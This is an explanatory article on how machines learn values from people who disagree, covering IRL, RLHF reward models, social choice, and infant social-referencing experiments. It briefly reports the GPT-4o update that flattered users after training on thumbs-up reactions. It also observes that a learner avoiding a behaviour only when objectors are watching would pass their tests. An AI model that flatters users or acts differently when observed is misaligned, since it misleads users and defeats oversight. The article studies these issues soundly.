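# Learning values by watching humans who disagree with each other

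## What does it mean to learn values by watching people?

Value learning is the attempt to get a machine to infer what people care about from evidence about them, and to act on it, without anyone first writing it all down. A child learns values from the adults around it in much the same way. Both depend on observers, the people whose acts, reactions or judgements the learner treats as evidence of what is good.

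The research is mostly in machine learning, but it borrows from developmental psychology and, more recently, from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how separate preferences combine into a collective decision. Researchers turned to social choice theory because people disagree. For example, one writer might be grateful for a harsh review that would make another stop writing. The standard methods were developed to infer what a single teacher wants, but companies now apply them to large groups of people.

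### Why not write the values down?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula captures the aim only roughly, and a robot that maximises it may score highly but leave the table dirty. Yet almost anyone can look at a table and tell whether it is clean. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that people judge language models' answers partly by tacit knowledge, and trade one aim off against another in ways they could not turn into a rule.

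Someone would also have to decide whose list to use. Cultures differ in what they find acceptable, so Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culturally-attuned AI* that a machine should pick up the values of the community where it works, as a child who grows up there does.

Written values do have advantages, and AI companies use them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make models harder to manipulate. They still prefer to cultivate judgement in most cases, because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. One example they give is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the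 person may generalise it into a broader habit of protecting itself.

A written document of principles doesn't get rid of disagreement either. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, someone must still decide who has a say in choosing the principles and how to combine what they propose.

### What people do

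The most direct evidence of people's values is their behaviour. In imitation learning, engineers train a system to take the same action its demonstrators would take in the same situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to what happens, that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward function and searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

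The extra step is useful because a reward function can carry over to situations the demonstrators never faced. Oliveira and colleagues tested this with a cooking game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, and gave each a kitchen with onions close to the stove. The other player, in fact a computer program, had a longer walk to its onions and kept calling for help. Passing an onion across took time and so lost the participant points. In the first round, Latino participants passed 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14.

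The researchers then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. Both functions rewarded putting onions in one's own pot, but they differed in how much they rewarded, for example, leaving an onion where the other cook could reach it. An agent with the Latino group's reward function shared more than an agent with the White group's, in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. It also gave away more money in an unrelated task about donating to a poorer agent, although the researchers had to match "onion" to "resource" by hand for that task.

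This experiment allows for differences between cultural groups but still assumes agreement within each group. Each group got one reward function, fitted to its members' pooled play. Yet the standard deviations in the first round were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, larger than either group's average and about two to three times the gap between the groups. Many people in each group must have behaved quite unlike the agent trained on their play.

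The assumption comes from how researchers usually pose the problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes IRL as assuming that the demonstrations come from one "expert policy", a way of choosing actions that is optimal for some unknown reward function. Many reward functions explain even a single expert's behaviour, so every IRL method needs a further criterion to choose among them. With several experts who want different things, there may be no single function that explains them all.

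### How people react

People also respond to what others do, with a smile, a frown or a complaint. Even infants use these responses. When they encounter an unfamiliar toy, they look at an adult's face before deciding how to treat it, which psychologists call social referencing.

Researchers have tried the same with machines. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a trainer's facial expressions as reward signals. One reason was that trainers who have to give explicit feedback tend to give plenty at first and very little later. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) also counts tone of voice and head gestures as evidence, though its own method works from faces. People can also object by turning a robot off. According to Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the robot should then conclude that the person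 thinks stopping is better than whatever it was about to do, since they could have let it carry on.

Chatbots can collect people's reactions in large numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to estimate the chance that a reply would earn a heart, then trained versions of the chatbot partly to raise that estimate. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone was also bubblier, and when the researchers pushed this kind of training too far, the chatbot repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

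OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar accident. An update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company thinks the new signal contributed to this behavior, along with other changes. A reaction is evidence of what pleased someone at that moment, which is not always what they would want on reflection.

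The way researchers label the data hides disagreement. In Meta's dataset, a reply is labeled 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. If one user loves a joke and another finds it insulting, the second user leaves the same 0 as someone who was indifferent. The model takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input, so its estimate can vary with the context, but it doesn't make separate estimates for people who like jokes and people who don't.

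### Which of two outcomes people prefer

Judging which of two things is better is often easier than judging how good either one is. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They used about an hour of these judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody had an obvious formula for.

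To learn from comparisons, engineers train a reward model: a model that gives each response a single score, chosen so that the scores predict which response people will prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

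If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 88%. Scores of 12 and 10 also give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, so this form of RLHF begins with imitation learning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the system's answers to a prompt, and the reward model learned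 from the pairwise comparisons in each ranking, of which a ranking of nine answers contains 36. Finally, the system answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

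The 88% could describe one person who would pick A 88 times out of a hundred, or a hundred people of whom 88 always pick A and 12 always pick B. The formula fits both cases with the same two scores. In the second case the 12 are neither careless nor undecided, yet their view appears in the scores only as a somewhat smaller lead for A. Christiano and colleagues refer throughout to "the human" and add a 10% chance that this human answers at random, so their model allows for error but not for a second person who wants something else.

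Any two of OpenAI's contractors gave the same judgement about 73% of the time. To save money, only one contractor labelled most of the comparisons, so the data mostly could not show where another would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the system to a particular group of contractors working under OpenAI's instructions, and not to human values in general. Halpern and colleagues say that the method treats annotators, the people who label or compare items for a dataset, as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the conflicts are real, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election, and in the idealised case the outcome follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

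All three kinds of evidence share this assumption, as the work of Jeon and colleagues shows. They treat a demonstration, a reaction and a comparison alike as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(β × r). Here r is the reward of the behaviour that the choice represents, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone who demonstrates a route around a rug has chosen it over every other route. Someone who approves of a robot's behaviour has preferred it to what they expected. This lets a robot combine a frown with a demonstration and a comparison, but it assumes that a single reward function r underlies them all.

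Suppose β is so large that people never choose the worse option. If one person chooses A over B and another chooses B over A, their choices together rule out every reward function that ranks either option above the other. The remaining reward functions rate A and B as equally good, though neither person believes they are.

The mathematics doesn't require a single r. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each agent its own weights over a common list of values, though so far they have tested this only in simulations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses one set of reward weights to explain demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

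### Nine people and a draft

A small example shows the difficulty. Someone shares a draft and asks what people think of it. The possible replies are blunt criticism, gentle criticism, and praise with no criticism. Nine people each rank all three.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Blunt | Gentle | Praise only |
| 4 | Gentle | Praise only | Blunt |

Social choice theorists call such a list of everyone's rankings a profile. All nine people rank gentle criticism above giving only praise. They disagree about blunt criticism, which five rank first and four rank last.

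The table does not show why the nine people disagreed. Some may have made a mistake, such as skimming the gentle reply and missing the criticism in it. Some may have read the situation differently or known different things about it, so that one person pictured a professional with a deadline and another a nervous beginner. And some may care more about candour and others about kindness, in which case more facts about the draft or its writer would not make them agree. A learner also has to tell errors from real differences in values, because the right response to the conflict partly depends on which it is.

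There are broadly three ways to handle a profile like this one. A majority approach acts on whatever more than half of the observers favour. A weighted approach gives some people's judgements more weight than others', as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text that disproportionately affects a minority group. A pluralistic approach keeps the two rankings separate and builds a system that can represent or serve both.

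## What do infants do when adults react to the same thing in opposite ways?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how infants learn from an adult's reaction to something new. Most of their experiments involve only one adult, so the infants never see adults disagree. But these experiments show how much infants learn from a single smile or frown, and the few studies of conflicting reactions are hard to interpret without knowing that.

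### The visual cliff

The best-known experiment on social referencing uses a visual cliff, a platform where the floor seems to drop away but strong glass supports the infant. In *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, Sorce and colleagues (1985) placed 12-month-old crawlers at the edge of an apparent 30 cm drop. Their mothers stood on the far side and silently held either a happy or a fearful expression. 74% of the infants whose mothers looked happy crossed, compared with none of those whose mothers looked fearful.

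Infants seem to rely on an adult's reaction mainly when they are unsure. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching module from the University of Washington, describes a version with a drop of a few centimetres. Nearly 75% of the infants never looked at their caregiver, and those who did look crossed even when they saw fear.

The 30 cm result is less clear than it sounds. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) point out in *Decisions at the Brink* that 11 of the 17 infants in the fear condition went over the brink onto the glass before retreating. On a real drop they would have fallen. Later work with real drops found that most 12-month-old crawlers can't manage 30 cm and avoid it, so many of the infants may have been wary before they saw their mother's face. Also, 40% of the infants dropped out, perhaps because a parent's frozen expression upset them.

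### Why a frown counts for more than a smile

The gap between 74% and zero could come from the happy face, the fearful face or both. Studies that add a neutral face help separate their effects. In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) review these studies and note that infants often treat a new object much the same after a neutral reaction as after a positive one, but hold back after a negative one. Negative reactions seem to influence infants more than positive ones do, which psychologists call a negativity bias.

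But few studies can confirm this. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life*, a meta-analysis of how infants pick up their parents' fears, covers 23 studies. Of these, 21 compared a fearful parent only with a positive one, and the other two also included a neutral parent.

Toddlers may have the bias because they mostly see friendly faces, so an unfriendly one stands out. Evolution may also have prepared infants to learn some fears faster than others. *Social cognition*, a review of how people learn from one another, mentions that infant monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching another monkey's fear, but do not learn to fear flowers that way.

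If infants give more weight to negative reactions than to positive ones, an infant who sees one parent delighted by a toy and the other alarmed by it should tend to leave it alone. A learner that averaged the two reactions would treat the toy as neutral.

The bias also affects how a learner should interpret a lack of reaction. Infants respond to a neutral face roughly as they do to an approving one. Meta's heart labels, by contrast, group indifference with dislike.

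### Do infants want information or comfort?

Infants may look at adults in these situations to find out about the object, or to get reassurance because something has unsettled them. Ehli, Wolf and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence for both accounts, which make opposite predictions about where infants look, in *Determining the Function of Social Referencing*.

| | If infants want information | If infants want comfort | What researchers found |
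|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do they look at more? | An unfamiliar adult | A familiar adult | Mostly the unfamiliar adult |
| What happens as the threat grows? | They look less, because the danger is clearer and there is less to find out | They look more | They look more, in the few studies that tested it |

So each account gets one result right. The preference for strangers is also hard to interpret. In many experiments the mother was close by, so an infant who wanted comfort could get it by touch without looking at her. The stranger was usually the experimenter, who may have seemed to know more about the toys. One team tested some infants at home, where the parent should be the expert, and those infants still looked more at the experimenter. The preference may also grow with age. Walden and Kim (2005), in *Infants' social looking toward mothers and strangers*, observed 61 infants at 18 and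 24 months and found that they looked at adults, especially strangers, more often and more quickly at 24 months.

Infants' behavior after looking is even less consistent. In one study in the review, infants looked longer at a new toy when their mother had reacted to it, but played with it more when a stranger had. Ehli and colleagues suggest that infants seek information when something is puzzling and comfort when it is frightening. When they proposed this, nobody had tested it by varying both the adult's familiarity and the level of threat.

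If infants want information when their parents disagree, they have a reason to compare the two reactions and trust whoever knows more. If they want comfort, they can simply turn to the calmer parent. According to *Hold on Tight! Linking Emotions and Actions in the Infant Brain* (2025), 12-month-olds do use the reactions of the adults who seem most knowledgeable.

### Eight women and two toys

In *Emotional Consensus Matters*, Fang and Xiao (2025) tested mixed reactions directly. They showed toddlers between one and two years old videos of eight women, each looking at an unfamiliar object in a box. A happy woman said that she really loved the toy, a sad one said that she didn't like it, and a neutral one said only that it was a toy. Four of the women reacted to one object, the "emotion object", and the other four reacted neutrally to a second object. Both objects then appeared side by side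 four times, for five seconds each, while a webcam recorded where the toddler looked.

In the first experiment, 39 toddlers saw four women react happily to the emotion object in one round and four women react sadly in another. In the second, 35 different toddlers saw two women react happily and two sadly in one round, and two react sadly and two neutrally in another.

| Reactions to the emotion object | Share of looking time on it | Share of first looks at it | Average number of gaze switches |
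|---|---|---|---|
| Four happy | 46.8% | 53.6% | 2.90 |
| Four sad | 45.2% | 41.2% | 2.51 |
| Two happy, two sad | 51.5% | 52.2% | 3.09 |
| Two sad, two neutral | 50.9% | 45.5% | 3.08 |

Fang and Xiao conclude that uniformly sad reactions discourage exploration and that mixed reactions encourage it. When they pooled the conditions, toddlers spent 46% of their looking time on the emotion object after uniform reactions and 51% after mixed ones. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.028). They suggest that disagreement leaves toddlers uncertain, so the toddlers look around for more information.

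The evidence for this is weak, and several of the p values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. After seeing four sad women, toddlers looked at the emotion object slightly less than half the time (p = 0.056), which hardly differed from how long they looked at it after seeing four happy women. The clearest result in the first experiment is that toddlers tended to look first at the other object after seeing four sad women (p = 0.014). Fang and Xiao had predicted that a uniformly negative reaction would instead draw toddlers' eyes to the emotion object.

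The main claim depends on comparing the two experiments. Fang and Xiao report nine such comparisons, across looking time, first looks and gaze switches. Three have p values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.015. A common correction for nine comparisons would require a p value below about 0.006, and none is that low. If disagreement makes toddlers search for information, pooled gaze switching should have risen. It went from 2.70 to 3.09, with a p value of 0.088.

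One of these comparisons also contains a misprint. For the difference in looking time between four sad women and a mix of two sad and two neutral ones, Fang and Xiao report a t statistic of 2.37 and a p value of 0.075. With 72 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.37 corresponds to a p value of about 0.02. Their reported effect size of 0.42 corresponds to a t of about 1.8, which matches the p value of 0.075, so the t is probably the error and the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

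Even a reliable difference between the experiments' results might have nothing to do with disagreement. The toddlers who saw uniform reactions were about 18 months old on average, while those who saw mixed reactions were about 15 months old, and toddlers change a lot in three months. The toddlers were also not randomly assigned to the experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Another possibility is that toddlers responded to how much sadness they saw. Both mixed conditions had half as many sad women as the all-sad condition, and toddlers behaved much the same in both. Fang and Xiao take this similarity as a sign that inconsistency matters whatever the emotions are. But the amount of sadness is a simpler explanation, and it fits the gaze switches at least as well. Toddlers switched least after seeing four sad women. After seeing four happy women, they switched almost as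 much as after mixed reactions, even though the happy women all agreed. The sadness explanation fits looking times less well, because these were similar in the all-happy and all-sad conditions. Fang and Xiao do not report a test comparing the all-happy condition alone with the mixed ones, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear what the toddlers' looking means, because they never had a chance to touch the objects, and a toddler who looks longer at a toy may not be any more willing to pick it up. In *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* (Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues, 2025), 54 infants watched actors whose faces were hidden move toys in a happy or an unhappy manner, and then played with the toys. The infants looked longer at the toys that the actors had moved happily, but touched both kinds for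 the same amount of time.

If the figure of 51.5% for two happy and two sad women is accurate, though, toddlers could have ended up with no preference between the objects in several ways. They may have averaged the reactions, dismissed them because they contradicted each other, or remembered that two women liked the toy and two did not, and seen no reason to side with either pair. The sad women do not seem to have outweighed the happy ones, as they would if toddlers had a strong negativity bias, but this is a weak test because even four sad women had only a slight effect. An even split also can't show whether toddlers follow a majority, a question that researchers have studied more closely in preschoolers.

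### Who is watching

In an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched two adults disagree about an action, though the study was not designed to examine disagreement. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a woman do something interesting with an object, such as pulling apart a dumbbell or pressing a buzzer with a stick. A second woman came in, saw her do it again and said angrily, "That's aggravating! That's so annoying!" The first woman calmly replied that she thought it was really interesting. The second woman repeated her complaint, then fell silent with a neutral face, and the infant got the object for 20 seconds. The researchers chose words that infants of this age would not usually understand, so the infants had to rely mainly on the women's faces and voices.

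Each infant went through this with three objects and could copy up to three actions. The 32 infants who had the angry woman still in the room copied 1.69 actions on average. Another 32 infants, who got the object after she had left, copied 2.78. A third group, who saw her react neutrally and stay, copied 2.28. In a second experiment, with 72 new infants, the angry woman always stayed but either faced the infant or turned her back and pretended to read a magazine. Infants copied 1.67 actions when she faced them and 2.71 when she turned away.

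The infants adjusted their copying to the person in front of them. If they had blended the two women's reactions into one opinion of the action, they would have copied it equally often in every case. Fear does not explain this well, because infants who had seen the anger showed no more distress than those who had seen a neutral reaction. Forgetting is also unlikely, because 14-month-olds in other research remembered for an hour which object had upset an adult.

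It is less certain that the infants were reasoning about what the woman could see. Turning her back also hid her face from them, and her face may simply have reminded them of her anger.

Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) later described the same hesitation in 15-month-olds. Younger infants may not learn from reactions aimed at someone else. In a 1983 study, 10-month-olds were less wary of a stranger after their mother spoke warmly to them about the stranger, but not after she greeted the stranger warmly. That study involved people and friendly reactions rather than objects and anger, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

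The infant has learned that an action annoys a particular person, and avoids it while that person is facing them. This is a sensible way to get along with two adults who have different rules, but it is not the same as learning that the action is wrong. The problem would be worse in a machine, because a system that gave up a behaviour only in front of the people who object to it would pass every test those people ran.

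### Whose taste it is

A learner can also take a reaction as a fact about the person who has it. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes the classic demonstration, an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik (1997). Infants aged 14 and 18 months chose crackers over broccoli, and an adult showed the opposite preference. When she later asked for some food without looking at either dish, the 14-month-olds gave her crackers, but the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli.

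The older infants ate the crackers themselves and gave the adult the broccoli, acting on two opposite reactions to the same food without having to decide whether broccoli is good. A learner that looks for a single reward function behind everyone's choices could not do this.

The experiment does not show that 18-month-olds understand differences of opinion. As the developmental psychologist Josef Perner and colleagues have argued, an infant could hand over the right food just by associating the woman with broccoli, without grasping that she and the infant see the same food differently. That association would be less useful for explaining the disagreement or predicting what she would think of a vegetable the infant had never seen her eat.

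A learner has to work out whether a reaction is about the person or the object. *Social cognition* points out that someone who recoils from an object may be showing that it is dangerous, or may just have a phobia. One person's reaction often isn't enough to tell which, but comparing several people's reactions can help. If everyone recoils, the object is probably the cause, but if only one person does, the disagreement is evidence that the cause may lie with that person.

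Infants also seem to interpret a reaction differently depending on how the adult addresses them. When an adult signals that a reaction is meant for them, for example with eye contact or a greeting, infants tend to take it as information about the object. Egyed and colleagues found that without such signals, infants link the reaction to that particular adult and expect her to act on it later.

This matters for the study with eight women, because each began with "Hi baby! Look here!" The greeting may have led the toddlers to hear "I love this toy" and "I don't like this toy" as conflicting claims about the toy rather than as two people's tastes. The result might have been different if the women had been talking to each other, but this is a guess because nobody has run that version.

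### When infants overrule their mothers

An infant at the edge of a drop can look at the drop as well as at the adult. To see how infants combine what they perceive with what an adult tells them, Karasik and colleagues built a platform with no glass over the drop, which they could adjust from 0 to 90 cm. An experimenter stayed close enough to catch anyone who fell. The researchers first measured the largest drop that each of 30 infants could crawl or walk down. They then asked the mothers to encourage or discourage their infants in any way that felt natural, at drops smaller and larger than that limit.

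Infants of all ages went down a 1 cm step even when their mothers told them not to. On larger drops, their behavior depended on experience. The 18-month-olds, who had been walking for about five months, followed their mothers' advice only on drops at the limit of their ability. They rarely tried to walk down anything much deeper, even when their mothers encouraged them. Often they found another way down, such as sitting and scooting, which no mother had suggested. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers were slightly more cautious and also followed their mothers' advice on somewhat easier drops.

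These infants hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, so they seem to have taken in the advice and then sometimes decided against it. Infants also trusted their own judgement less when it became less reliable. In an earlier experiment, researchers put 18-month-olds on slopes in shoes with slippery Teflon soles, and the infants followed their mothers' advice even on gentle slopes that they would normally have handled by themselves.

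Novice walkers, 12-month-olds who had been walking for about six weeks, did much worse. At 6 cm beyond their limit, they tried to walk over the edge on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 64% when their mothers told them to stop. Even at 90 cm, a drop greater than their own height, they stepped off on 30% of trials when their mothers told them to stop. Karasik and colleagues suggest that they lacked the experience to recognise the danger and did not realise that they lacked it.

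So a learner can reasonably give less weight to what people tell it when it has good evidence of its own, but only if it can judge how good that evidence is and the question is one that evidence can settle. A robot can measure a step if two people disagree about whether it can get down it, but it has nothing comparable to measure if they disagree about whether candour matters more than kindness.

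### From infants to machines

These experiments deal with toys, food and drops, not right and wrong, and most of the infants came from white families in North America. They describe what infants do, which is not in itself a reason for a machine to do the same. Researchers who want machines to learn a community's values from behaviour, as children do, can't get a rule from this work for how much weight to give each adult's reaction.

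The infants' behavior suggests what a learner has to record. An infant must remember who liked the broccoli to hand it to the right person, and who was annoyed by what to avoid annoying them. If a company stores only the total number of people who liked a model's reply, improving the model later won't recover who held which opinion.

In the broccoli experiment, infants only need to keep track of who likes what, because the adult asks for food for herself and so only her taste matters. A chatbot helping one person with a private letter is in much the same position. But someone choosing a single dish for the whole table may know exactly what everyone likes and still have to decide who will be disappointed.

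## What does an imitator learn when the people it copies want different things?

Infants can keep track of who liked what because they see each person react. An imitation learner often gets only recorded actions that don't show who wanted what. When the actions conflict, what it learns depends on its loss, the formula that measures how far its actions are from the ones it is copying.

### Two drivers and an obstacle

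Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, at position 0. One driver passes it on the left, at −1, and another on the right, at +1. An engineer trains a car to copy them by minimising squared error, the sum of the squared distances between the car's position and each driver's. If the car drives at position x, the sum is (x + 1)² + (x − 1)², or 2x² + 2. This is smallest when x is 0, so the car hits the obstacle. Adding more drivers would not help if they still split evenly between left and right.

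Other losses lead to other behaviour, especially if the drivers are not evenly split:

| What the car minimises | One driver left, one right | Three drivers left, two right |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Drives at 0 | Drives at −0.2 |
| Absolute error, which leaves the distances unsquared | Anywhere from −1 to +1 does equally well | Drives at −1 |
| Error in predicted probabilities | Goes left half the time and right half the time | Goes left 60% of the time and right 40% |

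A car trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what people did. Minimising absolute error gives the median instead, which for the five drivers means copying the majority. A car that models the whole distribution reproduces both routes, but only if the engineer lets the distribution have two peaks. If it has to be a single bell curve, the best fit is centred on 0, and the car's most likely position is again where the obstacle is. The car also has to stick to one side. If it draws a new position at every moment without regard to where it already is, it may set off to the left and then swerve right.

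Language models predict a probability for each possible next word, so they learn the mix of behaviors in the people they copy. If half the contractors who write example answers review drafts bluntly and half gently, a model that imitates them should produce some reviews of each kind, rather than reviews that are all moderately blunt. But unless the prompt indicates which kind to give, the model picks at random, so a nervous beginner gets a blunt review half the time.

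### One reward for sharers and keepers

Both drivers want to get past the obstacle, so they may not disagree about anything that matters. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can capture this agreement, depending on which features, or aspects of a situation, the engineers let the reward function respond to. Suppose the only feature is whether the car hits the obstacle. Neither driver hits it, so the inferred function penalises collisions and treats both sides of the road as equally good. A car that follows this function passes safely on either side. If the only feature were the car's position, the drivers' positions would average 0, and the inferred function would rate every position equally.

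IRL does worse when people want different ends. Imagine a game in which half the demonstrators always share and half never do. Maximum entropy IRL, a standard version, looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrators' average and is otherwise as random as possible. If sharing has a reward of θ and keeping has a reward of 0, the learner shares with this probability:

P(share) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1)

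The demonstrators share 50% of the time overall, so θ must be 0. The learner treats sharing and keeping as equally good and shares half the time, which none of the people it watched do.

If 70% of people always share, θ is about 0.85. A learner that follows the formula then shares 70% of the time, but one that takes the action with the highest reward always shares, and the 30% of people who never share have no effect on its behaviour.

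Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove a general version of this result. If IRL treats a mixed group as one expert, the learner does exactly as well as the average demonstrator, provided each demonstrator contributes the same amount of data. Beliaev and Pedarsani have in mind people who differ in skill at the same task, but in the sharing game, the sharers and the keepers would each consider the learner half wrong.

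### One goal, pursued with varying skill

Watching several people should help a learner work out what they want if they all want the same thing, because many reward functions can explain what any one person does. A commuter who takes the coast road may like the view or may just want the shortest route. If a second commuter takes the coast road in a town where it is the long way round, the view becomes the more likely explanation. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when observing two experts with the same reward function is enough to determine that function, up to a constant. The experts have to act in different environments or differ in how much they care about later rewards, and these differences have to be large enough to rule out the other explanations. If one commuter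 likes the view and the other wants the shortest route, combining their routes can mislead the learner about both.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also assume a single true reward, but they allow people to be bad at pursuing it. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator an error ε, which distorts their view of what is rewarding, and a precision β, which measures how consistently they act on that view. For a single choice, the chance that person i picks an option is proportional to exp(βᵢ × (r + εᵢ)), where r is the option's true reward.

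The program starts with a guess at all these numbers, predicts how each person would behave, and compares the prediction with what they did. It adjusts each person's error to reduce that person's gap, and the shared reward to reduce everyone's gaps together. When adjusting the shared reward, it gives more weight to more precise people, much as researchers weight annotators by reliability. It also lowers its estimate of a person's precision if they do worse than it predicted, then repeats the process. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large errors because the program could otherwise set the shared reward to zero and attribute all behaviour to personal error.

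IRLEED works well on tasks with a clear goal. In a simulated moon landing with three erratic and biased computer programs as demonstrators, it scored 28% higher than the best demonstrator. A comparable method that treated the three as one expert scored 32% lower than the best demonstrator. In a simple grid world, IRLEED beat ordinary IRL by about 30% on average. But the researchers drew each demonstrator's errors there at random around the true reward, so the errors tended to cancel out.

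Differences in values don't cancel out like this. Suppose 70% of people (the sharers) give sharing a reward of +1 and 30% (the keepers) give it −1. If the program penalises the square of each error, the single reward it learns for everyone settles at the average, 0.4. The sharers have an error of 0.6 and the keepers an error of 1.4, so the keepers look more than twice as biased only because there are fewer of them.

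Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the engineer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, instead of estimating anyone's errors. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within that limit, so each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. They prove that this can home in on the right rewards in cases where maximum entropy IRL stays wrong by a fixed amount.

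If some demonstrators share and others keep, though, this method also rates the two options almost equally. Suppose the rewards for sharing and keeping add up to 1, and no demonstrator picks an option whose reward is more than 0.1 below the other's. The sharers' choices then rule out any reward function that puts keeping more than 0.1 ahead, and the keepers' choices rule out any that puts sharing more than 0.1 ahead. The remaining functions give each option a reward between 0.45 and 0.55.

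### One goal, with personal styles

Even skilled people who agree on the goal can behave very differently. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier research in which airline pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one flight and ignore the rest.

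Chen and colleagues want to use all the data. They treat each person's reward as the sum of a task reward that everyone shares and a strategy reward that depends on personal style. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake.

The engineer first sorts the demonstrations by strategy. For each strategy, the program trains a separate neural network to score behaviour, rewarding moves that look like the demonstrators' and penalising moves that look like the program's own imitation of them. At the same time, it trains another network on what all the strategies' scores have in common, through a technique called distillation, and penalises each strategy's network for straying far from this common one. The common network becomes the task reward, and the rest of each strategy's score is style. The researchers tested this in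 two simulated tasks and with a robot that plays table tennis. The recovered task reward correlated strongly with the true one, and the program could also imitate the separate strategies.

This approach assumes that people put the task ahead of their style. That is reasonable in tennis, where a player who keeps losing will usually change tactics. It is less clear for someone reviewing a friend's draft. One reviewer may be gentle because it helps the writer improve, which makes gentleness a matter of style. Another may care more about sparing the writer's feelings than improving the draft, so gentleness is part of the goal.

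### Separate values for separate groups

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them, not that everyone has the same goal. Their program groups people by these priorities.

The program starts with a list of values, such as safety and comfort, and pairs of recorded behaviours. Each person says which behaviour in a pair is safer, which is more comfortable, and which they prefer overall. The program uses the answers about single values to learn one reward function per value, shared by everyone, and the overall preferences to learn a set of weights for each group. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their preferences, recalculates the weights and reward functions,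 and reassigns people. It also learns a way of behaving for each group, and people keep comparing examples of the behaviour it has learned so far.

A program like this can put the sharers in one group and the keepers in another, so it doesn't need a policy of sharing half the time. Adding groups lets the program predict each person better but makes the groups harder to tell apart.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents used five different sets of weights to balance professional procedure against saving lives whatever the consequences. The program found four or five groups, whose weights predicted about 97% of the agents' preferences in new comparisons. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 different sets of weights for reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The program found between four and six groups and predicted about 91% of preferences.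 So it merged many agents with different priorities, with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

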